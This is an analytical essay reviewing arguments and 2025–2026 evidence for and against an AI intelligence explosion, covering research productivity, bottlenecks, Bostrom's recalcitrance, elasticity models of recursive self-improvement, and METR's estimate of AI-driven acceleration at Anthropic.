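Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish live near the surface and bite within minutes. The rest are warier and live deeper, so each catch takes longer. Economists call the progress that a fixed amount of research produces "research productivity", and it has fallen in many fields.

A billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991 while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent, so each dollar bought roughly half as much growth as before. The most relevant case is computer chips, whose capacity doubles about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues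 calculated in 2020 that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that the doublings continued only because the industry kept adding researchers and money. Stricter testing rules may explain part of the fall in drugs, but regulation doesn't explain the fall in semiconductor productivity.

Easy discoveries run out whether humans or machines do the research, though AI researchers might do better than human ones. Thorstad concedes that part of the difficulty of finding new ideas comes from the years people need to learn what their predecessors discovered, and that machines handle large stocks of knowledge well.

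In *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, a clip from a podcast interview, Chollet applies a similar argument to science as a whole. He cites work by Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the importance of major discoveries over the past century or more. The ratings suggest a steady rate of progress, although the number of scientists grew exponentially. Chollet attributes this to friction, since newcomers have more to learn, larger research communities spend more time keeping in touch, and scientists have already run the cheap experiments. But he also suggests that society adjusts its spending to keep progress steady, because people expect steady progress. If so, the steady rate partly reflects how much effort people chose to make, and it is a poor guide to what a sudden, large increase in effort would do.

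The main gap in the argument from the pond is that the number of researchers can grow faster than the difficulty of making discoveries. In a blog post about the paper, Thorstad argued that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, the doublings must slow down even when AI does all the research. A commenter on *Summary*, a digest of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that this is wrong, though the paper itself avoids the mistake. If AI's research output grows faster than the difficulty does, the doublings speed up.

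The table gives an invented example in which each doubling of AI's ability also doubles the research it can do in a month. Each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before in the mild case, and three times as much in the steep case.

| Doubling | Research done per month | Work needed, mild case | Months taken, mild case | Work needed, steep case | Months taken, steep case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
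| 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 18 | 9 | 36 | 18 |
| 3 | 4 | 27 | 6.8 | 108 | 27 |
| 4 | 8 | 40.5 | 5.1 | 324 | 40.5 |
| 5 | 16 | 60.8 | 3.8 | 972 | 60.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the mild case, each doubling still comes sooner than the last, and any number of them would fit into four years. In the steep case, the fifth doubling alone takes five years. Doublings slow down only if each one takes more than twice as much work as the one before. Thorstad is right that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement, but the growth in effort compounds too. After ten doublings in the mild case, the work needed for the next one has grown about 58-fold and the effort available has grown 1,024-fold.

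At one doubling every two years, chips went through 21 or 22 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity means that each doubling took only about 14 per cent more research than the one before. If AI did all of this research, and twice the computing power meant twice the research, chip progress would accelerate steeply. Those are large assumptions, since many copies of one model may have the same ideas, and a chip maker needs factories as well as ideas. But the eighteen-fold fall doesn't by itself count against an intelligence explosion. It has to be compared with the extra research effort AI can supply, a balance that economists express as an elasticity.

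### Steps that can't be hurried

A bottleneck can hold up progress even when ideas are plentiful. Thorstad takes the arithmetic from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and a machine can speed up 90 hours of the work without limit. The rest still takes ten hours, so the whole job gets at most ten times faster. Most of the gain comes early. Doing the 90 hours of work ten times faster cuts the total to 19 hours, and doing it a hundred times faster cuts the total only to 10.9.

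The slow tenth might be software or hardware. Computer scientists have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for decades, and some may already perform nearly as well as possible. Better hardware requires people to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity. Thorstad accepts that all this could go faster, but doubts that every part could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

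He also writes that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an intelligence explosion, but this doesn't follow from the arithmetic. If a tenth of the work can't be sped up, the limit is a tenfold speed-up, which would still fit a decade of research into a year. That limit rises if somebody finds a way around the slow step, as car makers did when they began simulating many of the crashes they once had to stage. Reducing the fixed share of the work from a tenth to a hundredth raises the limit from ten to a hundred. The argument is therefore stronger against the claim that growth will keep accelerating through many orders of magnitude than against the claim that there will be a large but limited burst.

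Experiments may be the hardest bottleneck to remove. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulates agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. More intelligent agents more often pick the best available hypothesis instead of a random one, but a test takes the same amount of time for every agent. If a tenth of all guesses succeed, an agent that always picks the best hypothesis makes discoveries about five times as fast as one that picks it a tenth of the time and otherwise guesses. As the success rate of guesses falls towards zero, this advantage approaches its limit of ten times. In the simulations, even the perfect agent needed 902 units of time to make all the gains it could find when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when each test was a hundred times faster.

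The limit of ten follows from the assumption that a better mind chooses better tests but never designs quicker ones, whereas good experimenters do both. Luuk also accepts that the bottleneck is much weaker in purely digital work, which includes much of AI research. So slow experiments may be less of an obstacle to AI improving AI than to the improved AI transforming medicine or manufacturing. That still matters, because there may be no break in history without such changes.

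Thorstad returns to Moore's law to illustrate physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and at that size quantum effects begin to interfere. Packing more of them into the same area produces heat that the chip can't shed safely, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad infers that any path to better AI will eventually meet similar obstacles.

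Self-improving AI could take a long time to reach physical limits. Chalmers agrees that most feedback loops in nature run out of energy or some other resource, but thinks that foreseeable supplies will last for many generations of AI. The human brain runs on about twenty watts, so physics allows human-level thought at that power. Computing power can also keep growing after transistors stop shrinking, because companies can buy more chips. A ceiling supports the sceptic's case only if it is low, and the history of transistors doesn't show that it is. Shortages of electricity and factories are a more immediate problem, but they are bottlenecks that slow progress mainly because building takes time.

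### More computing power and disappointing software

Thorstad adds that even if computing power keeps growing, AI may not improve as fast. Thompson and colleagues (2022) looked at chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially while results improved only linearly. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million. Anyone who thinks intelligence is proportional to hardware must say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and explain what that means. If intelligence instead lags behind hardware, exponential growth in intelligence would require hardware to grow faster than exponentially.

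Research on scaling laws, which relate a neural network's errors to the size of its training, also suggests that self-improving AI might slow down. The relationship is a power law, in which each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error that training can remove by about the same percentage. Each further cut therefore takes ten times as much computing power as the last.

This is the weakest of the five reasons because, as with AI benchmarks, whether progress is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. A chess program that gains 400 rating points every decade improves linearly in points, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow about tenfold each decade.

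Thorstad foresaw part of this complaint and invited defenders to name a measure that does grow exponentially, noting that nobody had yet offered a plausible one. METR's time horizon is now a serious candidate, which makes it hard to keep claiming that exponential inputs produce linear gains at best. It doesn't show that AI is getting more out of each unit of computing power, because spending on chips and research has also soared.

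In 2000, Lanier offered a different explanation for poor returns on hardware: programmers don't write much better software as computers get faster. Around 1990, his laptop took about an hour to index its files for searching. Ten years later, the same job ran overnight on a laptop that was far faster and had far more storage. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to disks. Many algorithms also take much more than twice as long when the amount of data doubles. For example, comparing every file with every other file takes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 files and about two million for 2,000.

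Lanier's main complaint was that software "breaks before it bends", so it has to be perfect in an untidy world. As programs grow, engineers spend more and more effort making old parts work with new ones. Some of his colleagues hoped that a neural network running on top of this old software would become clever enough to rewrite it. Lanier replied that in every known example, the layers of a system that change fast can't change very much. Germs adapt quickly to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. If hardware kept improving and software didn't, he expected "a planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone would work in computer maintenance.

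This argument has fared badly as a forecast. Lanier wrote that there was no evidence people could write software that would start computers designing their own successors, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Deep learning also avoids some of the brittleness. Engineers train a network on examples instead of writing its rules line by line, and the result copes with misspelled and ambiguous requests that would have stopped an older program. Lanier did allow for exceptions, saying that faster hardware would not overcome the problems of software "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", and deep learning is arguably such an achievement.

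Lanier's worry about maintenance is still relevant. Trained networks run on ordinary software, with all its old layers, and AI can write a lot of code without that code being easy to maintain. Lanier asked whether software is unwieldy because of human error or because of its nature, and suspected that some of its failings would persist if machines did the programming. If so, AI programmers will spend a growing share of their time on repairs. That would make each improvement harder than the last, as in the pond, but it would slow overall progress only if the repair work grew faster than the supply of AI programmers.

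### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

These doubts would matter less if there were a strong argument for an explosion, and Thorstad examines the two best-known arguments. Chalmers relies on the claim that if one system is 10 per cent more intelligent than another, the best system it can design will be at least 10 per cent more intelligent than the best the other can design. He calls this a proportionality thesis, and suspects that the gains would be larger. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important, even though the difference in design ability between them was, he says, relatively small.

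Thorstad objects that the Turing example is a single case from the early days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that the thesis would still hold after many rounds of improvement. The example also conflates intelligence with the ability to design things. Some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Restating the thesis in terms of design ability alone doesn't help, because Turing's computers may have had none, and his achievement is a reason to think he was much better at design than the average person.

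This refutes the Turing example, but a weaker version of the thesis than the one Thorstad attacks would be enough. Chalmers notes that it only has to hold for one type of system, for long enough to reach superintelligence. If superintelligence means a hundredfold increase in intelligence and each generation gains 10 per cent, that takes 49 generations. This is still a long run of undiminished gains, and Chalmers gives little evidence for it beyond the claim that the space of possible minds is vast and offers many routes to greater intelligence.

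In a later reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers wrote that his argument may depend largely on this thesis, and regretted that none of the commentators had concentrated on it. He also repeated a parody he heard from a teacher at a talk in Berkeley. In it, a superteacher is someone who has learned to teach better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". This argument is flawed, probably because it assumes proportionality. A teacher who is 10 per cent better doesn't reliably produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and the human brain limits what any pupil can learn. AI designers have an advantage over teachers, because they can rebuild the learner as well as the lessons. But defenders have to argue for this separately, because Good's reasoning doesn't include it.

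Chalmers has a fallback argument that doesn't depend on proportionality. Even if minds can't get much cleverer than ours, greater speed and numbers might produce something close to an explosion. He imagines a being that achieves in one second as much as the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. But the project also had to build enormous plants to enrich uranium, and faster thinking could not have built them in a second.

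### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's argument starts from an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. Bostrom expects AI to attract more money and talent once it reaches the human level. He also expects a later point, which he calls crossover, after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, uses an example to show how far an ordinary company is from crossover. If Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its staff spent 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches, they would save only 0.05 per cent of their time. Bostrom concludes that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence will probably take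 between minutes and years, not decades.

The conclusion depends on what happens to recalcitrance. The table assumes that optimisation power is proportional to intelligence.

| As intelligence doubles, recalcitrance … | Growth in intelligence | Work for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| halves | hyperbolic | the same |
| stays constant | exponential | twice as much |
| doubles | linear | four times as much |

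Bostrom's hyperbolic model uses the top row. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, works out the bottom row and finds it plausible because a system would make the easy improvements to itself first. Benthall also tries to estimate recalcitrance for prediction, a central ability. A system could make its calculations more accurate until they were perfect, and faster until it reached the limit of its hardware. It could intelligently improve its starting assumptions only by learning from data, and to get more data it would have to interact with the outside world. These limits are real, but Benthall doesn't show that AI is near them, and an AI company can buy hardware and collect data. Benthall accepts that the argument isn't decisive.

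Thorstad finds most of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance modest or empty. Engineers might quickly improve the first computer copy of a human brain, feed an AI more text, or run it on more hardware. These gains are believable, but none leads to sustained explosive growth, and Bostrom himself expects diminishing returns on brain copies. Bostrom also suggests that a single insight might produce superintelligence, or that AI might start to improve rapidly once its general reasoning is good enough, but Thorstad answers that this merely restates the hypothesis. The idea about text is already dated. Bostrom pictured a human-level AI that leaps ahead by reading the internet, and a participant in *Superintelligence 6* asked why its builders wouldn't have given it the internet long before. Developers of large language models have since trained them on internet text without waiting for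 human-level AI.

Bostrom argues from history that recalcitrance is falling. He supposes that the capacity of AI systems doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad replies that the effort wasn't constant, because the research needed for each doubling of hardware rose eighteen-fold. He also argues that intelligence didn't double along with hardware, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

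The figure of eighteen can't support that conclusion on its own. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit gained. The number of transistors on a chip, doubling every two years, grew about three-million-fold over the same period, so the effort per added transistor fell enormously. Each doubling took about 1.14 times as much work as the last, which puts chips close to the top row of the table. Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends almost wholly on his other objection, that intelligence lags far behind hardware, and that objection leads back to the dispute over scales. Transistor counts don't support Bostrom's case either, because they don't show how hard it is to make an AI more intelligent.

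### How much evidence is enough?

Thorstad calls the singularity hypothesis extraordinary, meaning that it has a low probability before anyone considers the specific evidence for it. Strong evidence can raise that probability quickly. Suppose someone gives the hypothesis a probability of 1 per cent and then finds evidence that is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The probability rises to about 9 per cent. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises it to about 50 per cent. The burden of proof is therefore a reason to ask for good evidence, but it doesn't affect whether that evidence will be found.

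People also disagree about how low an initial probability to give the singularity hypothesis. A commenter on *Summary* cites an analysis by Roodman (2020) in which long-run economic growth looks hyperbolic, so continued hyperbolic growth would be unsurprising. This supports the hypothesis only a little, because hyperbolic trends can end, as the one in world population did, and the commenter grants that a fast-growing economy doesn't imply a singularity in intelligence.

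Another commenter on *Summary* asks why the growth has to last, since after a few days of it people might no longer be the most intelligent agents on Earth or in control of their future. The answer in the discussion was that a short acceleration would be like population growth from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but not a singularity. That reply is weak because population growth only added more people, whereas losing control of the future would be a break in history even if the growth then stopped. But the claim that AI will soon overtake people is much weaker than the claim that it will become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent, and most of Thorstad's reasons concern the stronger claim.

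Thorstad's five reasons also overlap. The burden of proof is a standard for judging evidence and can't slow anything down. If the hypothesis starts with a low probability because ideas get harder to find and bottlenecks are common, then listing those facts as further reasons counts them twice. Three of the other four reasons draw on evidence from Moore's law. Thorstad admits that performance may lag behind computing power because each improvement is harder than the last, and says that this would move the problem without solving it. That is fair, but lagging performance and harder improvements would then be one problem. Physical limits are a separate reason in principle, but in practice they either lie far off or act as bottlenecks, as the shortage of factories does.

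Two largely independent obstacles remain, the rising difficulty of research and the steps that can't be sped up. A defender of the singularity hypothesis has to explain how AI would overcome both. A vast supply of AI researchers could make up for harder problems but might still have to wait for factories to be built or experiments to finish, and removing those delays would not make the problems easier.

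## How strong is the self-improvement loop so far?

AI progress accelerates by itself only if extra researchers speed research up more than harder problems slow it down. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) express this as a condition that AI companies could test with their own data. They roughly estimate that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger.

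### The elasticity condition

Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a better method lets developers train an equally good AI model with half the computing power. Efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026 on one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019.

Higher efficiency affects the search for further improvements by two routes. One is direct: past discoveries may help with the next ones, but they also use up the easy ideas. The other runs through AI itself. Greater efficiency yields more capable models from the same chips, and those models help with the research. Cunningham and colleagues describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. They multiply the elasticities along a route and then add the routes together:

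total elasticity = direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research)

Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes models 2 per cent more capable, and a 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up research by 0.2 per cent. The total is 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.8. If AI becomes more useful to researchers, so that the same gain in capability speeds up research by 0.35 per cent, the total rises to 0.4 + 2 × 0.35 = 1.1.

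Progress speeds up by itself when the total is above 1. At exactly 1, doubling efficiency also doubles the monthly gain, so each doubling takes as long as the last. In the table, the first doubling takes twelve months and nobody adds staff or chips.

| Doubling of efficiency | Months taken, elasticity 0.5 | Months taken, elasticity 1 | Months taken, elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
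| 2 | 17 | 12 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| 4 | 34 | 12 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 48 | 12 | 3 |
| First five together | 135 | 60 | 34 |
| All further doublings included | no limit | no limit | 41 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, progress continues but gradually slows, while with 1.5, growth is hyperbolic and infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Of the two invented cases in the discussion of Thorstad's pond, the one where each doubling took 1.5 times as much work as the last has an elasticity of about 1.4, and the one where it took three times as much has an elasticity of about 0.4.

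On this model, an intelligence explosion might not follow once machines could design machines, though I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would. If ideas got harder to find quickly enough, the total could stay below 1 even with AI doing all the research. It could also pass 1 while people were still doing part of the work.

A total above 1 can also fall back below it. If AI can improve only some of the processes involved in training a model, the others become bottlenecks. Some processes also have limited room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves half of what the hardware allows, research can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up the parts of research it is good at and progress then stalls on the rest.

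### Nine per cent against fifteen

To quantify the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it in terms of three things: how much a given growth in research effort increases efficiency, how much a gain in efficiency increases capability, and how much a gain in capability increases research effort.

For the first, they note that efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research staff and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled, so tripling effort triples efficiency. For the second, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which tripling efficiency adds about seven points. The loop therefore sustains itself if seven more points of capability triple the research effort, because that produces the next tripling of efficiency. With continuous compounding, this comes to about 15 per cent more research effort per point.

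Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if the switch had made its research 15 per cent more productive. The choice of scale doesn't matter here, unlike in most arguments about how fast AI is improving. If Epoch had made each point twice as large, the threshold and the measured gain per point would both roughly double.

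The actual gain per point is much harder to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, together with its first coding agent, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic staff were reporting in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, tripling efficiency less than doubles research effort, but the next tripling requires research effort to triple.

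The fourfold figure is probably too high. Engineers can finish individual tasks much faster while the whole research programme speeds up less, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing its sample size, wording and coarse questions.

But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI went from being of doubtful help to being used every day. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure has been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

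The threshold is uncertain too. One cited estimate has efficiency growing tenfold a year when every stage of training is included. If that is right and research inputs still only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent and the loop is already strong enough. Other evidence suggests the threshold may be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than threefold and efficiency isn't keeping up, each unit of effort produces less improvement and the threshold rises. The claim that the loop falls short is a reasonable best guess, but the loop's estimated strength is within a factor of two of the threshold, and published figures for a single input differ by more than that.

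The calculation also leaves out money. More capable models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for the chips and data used to produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues expect this wider loop to be slower, but it could keep progress accelerating even if better algorithms alone could not.

### How long each generation takes

In the standard equations, AI's capability reaches infinity at a finite date if the elasticity stays above 1. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. Real improvement comes in steps, because each new system has to be designed, trained and tested before it can help with the next. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

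In 1985, Solomonoff gave an example in which successive doublings of computer speed take two years, one year, six months and so on, for a total of four years. Yudkowsky later used the same series. Ord proves that a singularity in this strict sense requires the generation times to have a finite sum, and that it isn't enough for them to shrink towards zero. The table gives the years needed to complete a given number of generations under three assumptions.

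| Generations completed | Each takes half as long as the last | They take 2, 1, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 … years | Each takes half as long, down to a minimum of three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 4.2 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 3.996 | 5.9 | 5.25 |
| 100 | just under 4 | 10.4 | 27.75 |
| 1,000 | just under 4 | 15.0 | 252.75 |

In the middle case, the generation time eventually falls below any positive limit, but the total time grows without bound, so infinitely many generations would take forever. How much each generation improves on the last matters little. If the generation times have a finite sum, adding the same small amount of capability each time is enough to reach infinite capability in a finite time, but if the sum is infinite, no finite improvement per generation is enough, however large.

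Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to shrink towards zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, and designing a better training run takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that is a small part of what makes AI better at research, and the gains would soon run out if nothing else changed. He suggests that growth in an explosion might start at the pace of human research, speed up as AI shortened the loop, become a much faster exponential once the loop could get no shorter, and finally level off.

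Steady exponential growth would still be alarming. If each generation took three months and doubled AI's capability, the increase would be 16-fold in a year and about 4,000-fold in three. Ord's result seriously challenges the expectation that the growth rate will keep rising indefinitely, but it does much less to allay fears of a few years of very fast progress. Ord warns that AI research running at ten times its normal speed could be dangerous even if the shape of the growth curve never changed.

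The result also limits what measurements can show, because researchers can measure the elasticity only over the range they have observed, while a singularity depends on the loop's whole future path. An elasticity of 1.2 today could fall to 0.8 after two more doublings, or the reverse. Many economists' models would treat a growth rate that climbs from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent a month as hyperbolic, but even that need not lead to a singularity. Ord accepts that an elasticity above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but thinks it is weak evidence unless people also know how the elasticity is changing and how far the generation time can fall.

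### Can researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

AI companies test ideas by training models, which takes chips. If AI multiplied the number of researchers a hundredfold while the supply of chips stayed the same, the outcome would depend on whether good thinking can replace experiments. More researchers might design smaller and better-chosen tests, or they might wait longer for the same chips.

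Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is different from the total elasticity above. When it is greater than 1, each input can largely replace the other. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits the whole process, and when it is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. In a standard formula that starts with equal weight on both inputs, using a hundred times as much research labour with the same chips raises research effort about 35-fold if the elasticity is 2.6, but slightly less than doubles it if the elasticity is 0.5.

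In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper during those years, while researchers' pay rose. If the companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, that suggests computing power can substitute for researchers.

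The first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that chips and researchers are good substitutes. The second model assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the leading AI models of the day. Calculations had become cheaper, but leading AI models had grown so much that the price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages. This second model gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

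So the same 27 yearly observations support opposite conclusions. Under the first model, AI researchers could set off an explosion using existing chips, provided that ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. Under the second, this would require ideas to get easier to find so fast that a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

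The data are not enough to decide between the two models. Yearly figures for the computing power used in research were not available, so the estimates assume it was always one third of the amount used in training. Any other fixed fraction would give the same elasticities, but a fraction that changed over time could make both wrong, especially the second. A later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts experiments at 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, and final training runs at 10 per cent. The two figures may define research differently, but the gap between them shows how little outsiders know. In practice, the choice between the models depends on whether results from small experiments still hold in large AI models, because researchers need fewer chips where they do.

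*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines a different shortage, that of computing power to run the AI systems that do research. In its model, AI must improve in two ways at once. It must become able to do a larger share of research tasks, or the tasks left to people will slow overall progress. It must also use less computing power per task, or a fixed stock of chips will be spread ever more thinly over those tasks.

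Tadepalli estimates each kind of improvement as a return that has to exceed 1. The return for the share of tasks is 3.45, but the return for running costs is only 1.07. At that rate, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of 2 needed to sustain the next doubling. After allowing for uncertainty in every input, he finds an explosion in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulated cases. He says this is not the probability of an explosion, since it reflects the ranges he chose for the inputs. The model also omits computing power for experiments, the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu were trying to measure, so 49 per cent may be too high.

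### Naam's estimate and acceleration at Anthropic

The most detailed sceptical case of 2026 is *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* by the writer and technologist Ramez Naam. Naam (2026) expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, but argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone produce runaway growth. His reasons include that returns are diminishing sharply despite impressive benchmark scores, and that maintaining the present pace takes exponentially growing resources.

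Naam cites the model of Cunningham and colleagues. Their estimate of 9 per cent against 15 implies that the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be. Most of the gap between their estimate and Naam's could come from one number, how much more productive researchers have become. With the rest of the calibration unchanged, a loop five to ten times too weak corresponds to a productivity gain of only about 1.3 to 1.6 times over those 16 points, instead of four times. A gain that small is plausible. Technical workers in a METR survey published in May 2026 put their own gain at between 1.4 and 2 times, which would make the loop about 3.5 to 7 times too weak. Workers at an AI company may gain more than others do, and they have access to better models.

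The best evidence on the other side is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, staff and computing power. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the company's models have gained points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did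 not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

This is strong evidence against the view that AI makes no real difference to AI research, and it counts against Naam's claim in September that there were no signs of acceleration. It does not show that the loop has passed the threshold, because that depends on what would happen if staff and chips stopped growing, and both kept growing at Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has to triple each year to keep progress at its old pace. On that assumption, if people and chips supply the tripling and AI doubles effort on top of it, total effort grows sixfold a year and progress accelerates. Without the growth in people and chips, effort only doubles each year, so progress slows down. METR could therefore be right that progress accelerated and that AI caused most of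 the acceleration, even if the loop was still too weak to sustain itself.

Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Salvaggio points out that the assessment appeared shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, for which the company sought a valuation of 1.4 trillion dollars, and describes METR as close to the industry it monitors. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models for the work. These are reasons to be cautious about the figure of 1.9, though METR's published range already allows for a much lower one, and METR has criticised the company before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released the same day as the assessment,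 agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Mowshowitz noted that a doubled pace was several months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario, and that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He said the assessment had led many people to shorten their forecasts, but acknowledged that the estimates might be wrong or that progress might hit a bottleneck.

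Forecasts that people shortened because of METR's assessment are not independent evidence for its findings. They also predict when AI will take over AI research, while the elasticity condition is about how the pace of progress changes after that.

### Would faster AI research make AI better at everything?

Sceptics also object that, even if the loop is strong, AI might become superb at what AI research rewards and remain poor at much else. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating narrow capabilities, which feed back into research, from broad ones, which matter to the economy. They think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities in the near term, especially where computers can check the answers. The result might be rapid progress in mathematics and software but slow progress in messier fields.

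Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who expects superintelligence by 2030, answered several objections of this kind in November in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He agrees that today's AI is worse than people at almost every job, but argues that AI research is a good target for automation because progress in it is easy to check. Developers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters a new video game, or how many open problems in mathematics it solves. He adds that better learning methods tend to be useful everywhere. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also works for images and much else. Patel expects that if AI researchers made as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, the resulting systems would be better at nearly everything.

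Cindy Wu, a critic, replied that defining a good measure of general ability, and finding the data to train for it, is most of the work. Patel concedes that data matters a great deal. He and a student, Jerry Han, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. But most of the improvements in data came from better ways to filter text and generate artificial examples. Machine-learning researchers can do this without being experts in medicine or law, which suggests that AI could do it too.

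Patel's argument about data is a good answer to the claim that AI will have to wait for human experts in every field. His argument from the transformer is weaker, since people remember the inventions that spread and forget the ones that helped with a single task. A model that predicts text well may also still be bad at a job whose results take months to appear. His replies give reasons to expect broad gains if the loop is strong, but they don't establish that it is.

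The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) takes a middle position in *Lossy self-improvement*, written in March. He accepts that coding assistants are making very hard technical problems approachable, and he expects at least a year of rapid progress, but he thinks this kind of self-improvement does not lead to a fast takeoff.

The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is agnostic about an explosion and doubts that the dispute matters much in practice. He writes that AI is already superhuman in many respects, and that the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" whether or not it explodes in 2027. Ordinary exponential growth supports his view. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, without accelerating, it would be nearly five million times higher in 2040 than in 2026. That pace has so far required staff and computing power to triple too, and neither can do so for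 another fourteen years. But even half as many triplings would raise efficiency by a factor of more than 2,000. AI may therefore far surpass people even if the singularity hypothesis, which requires sustained acceleration, is false.

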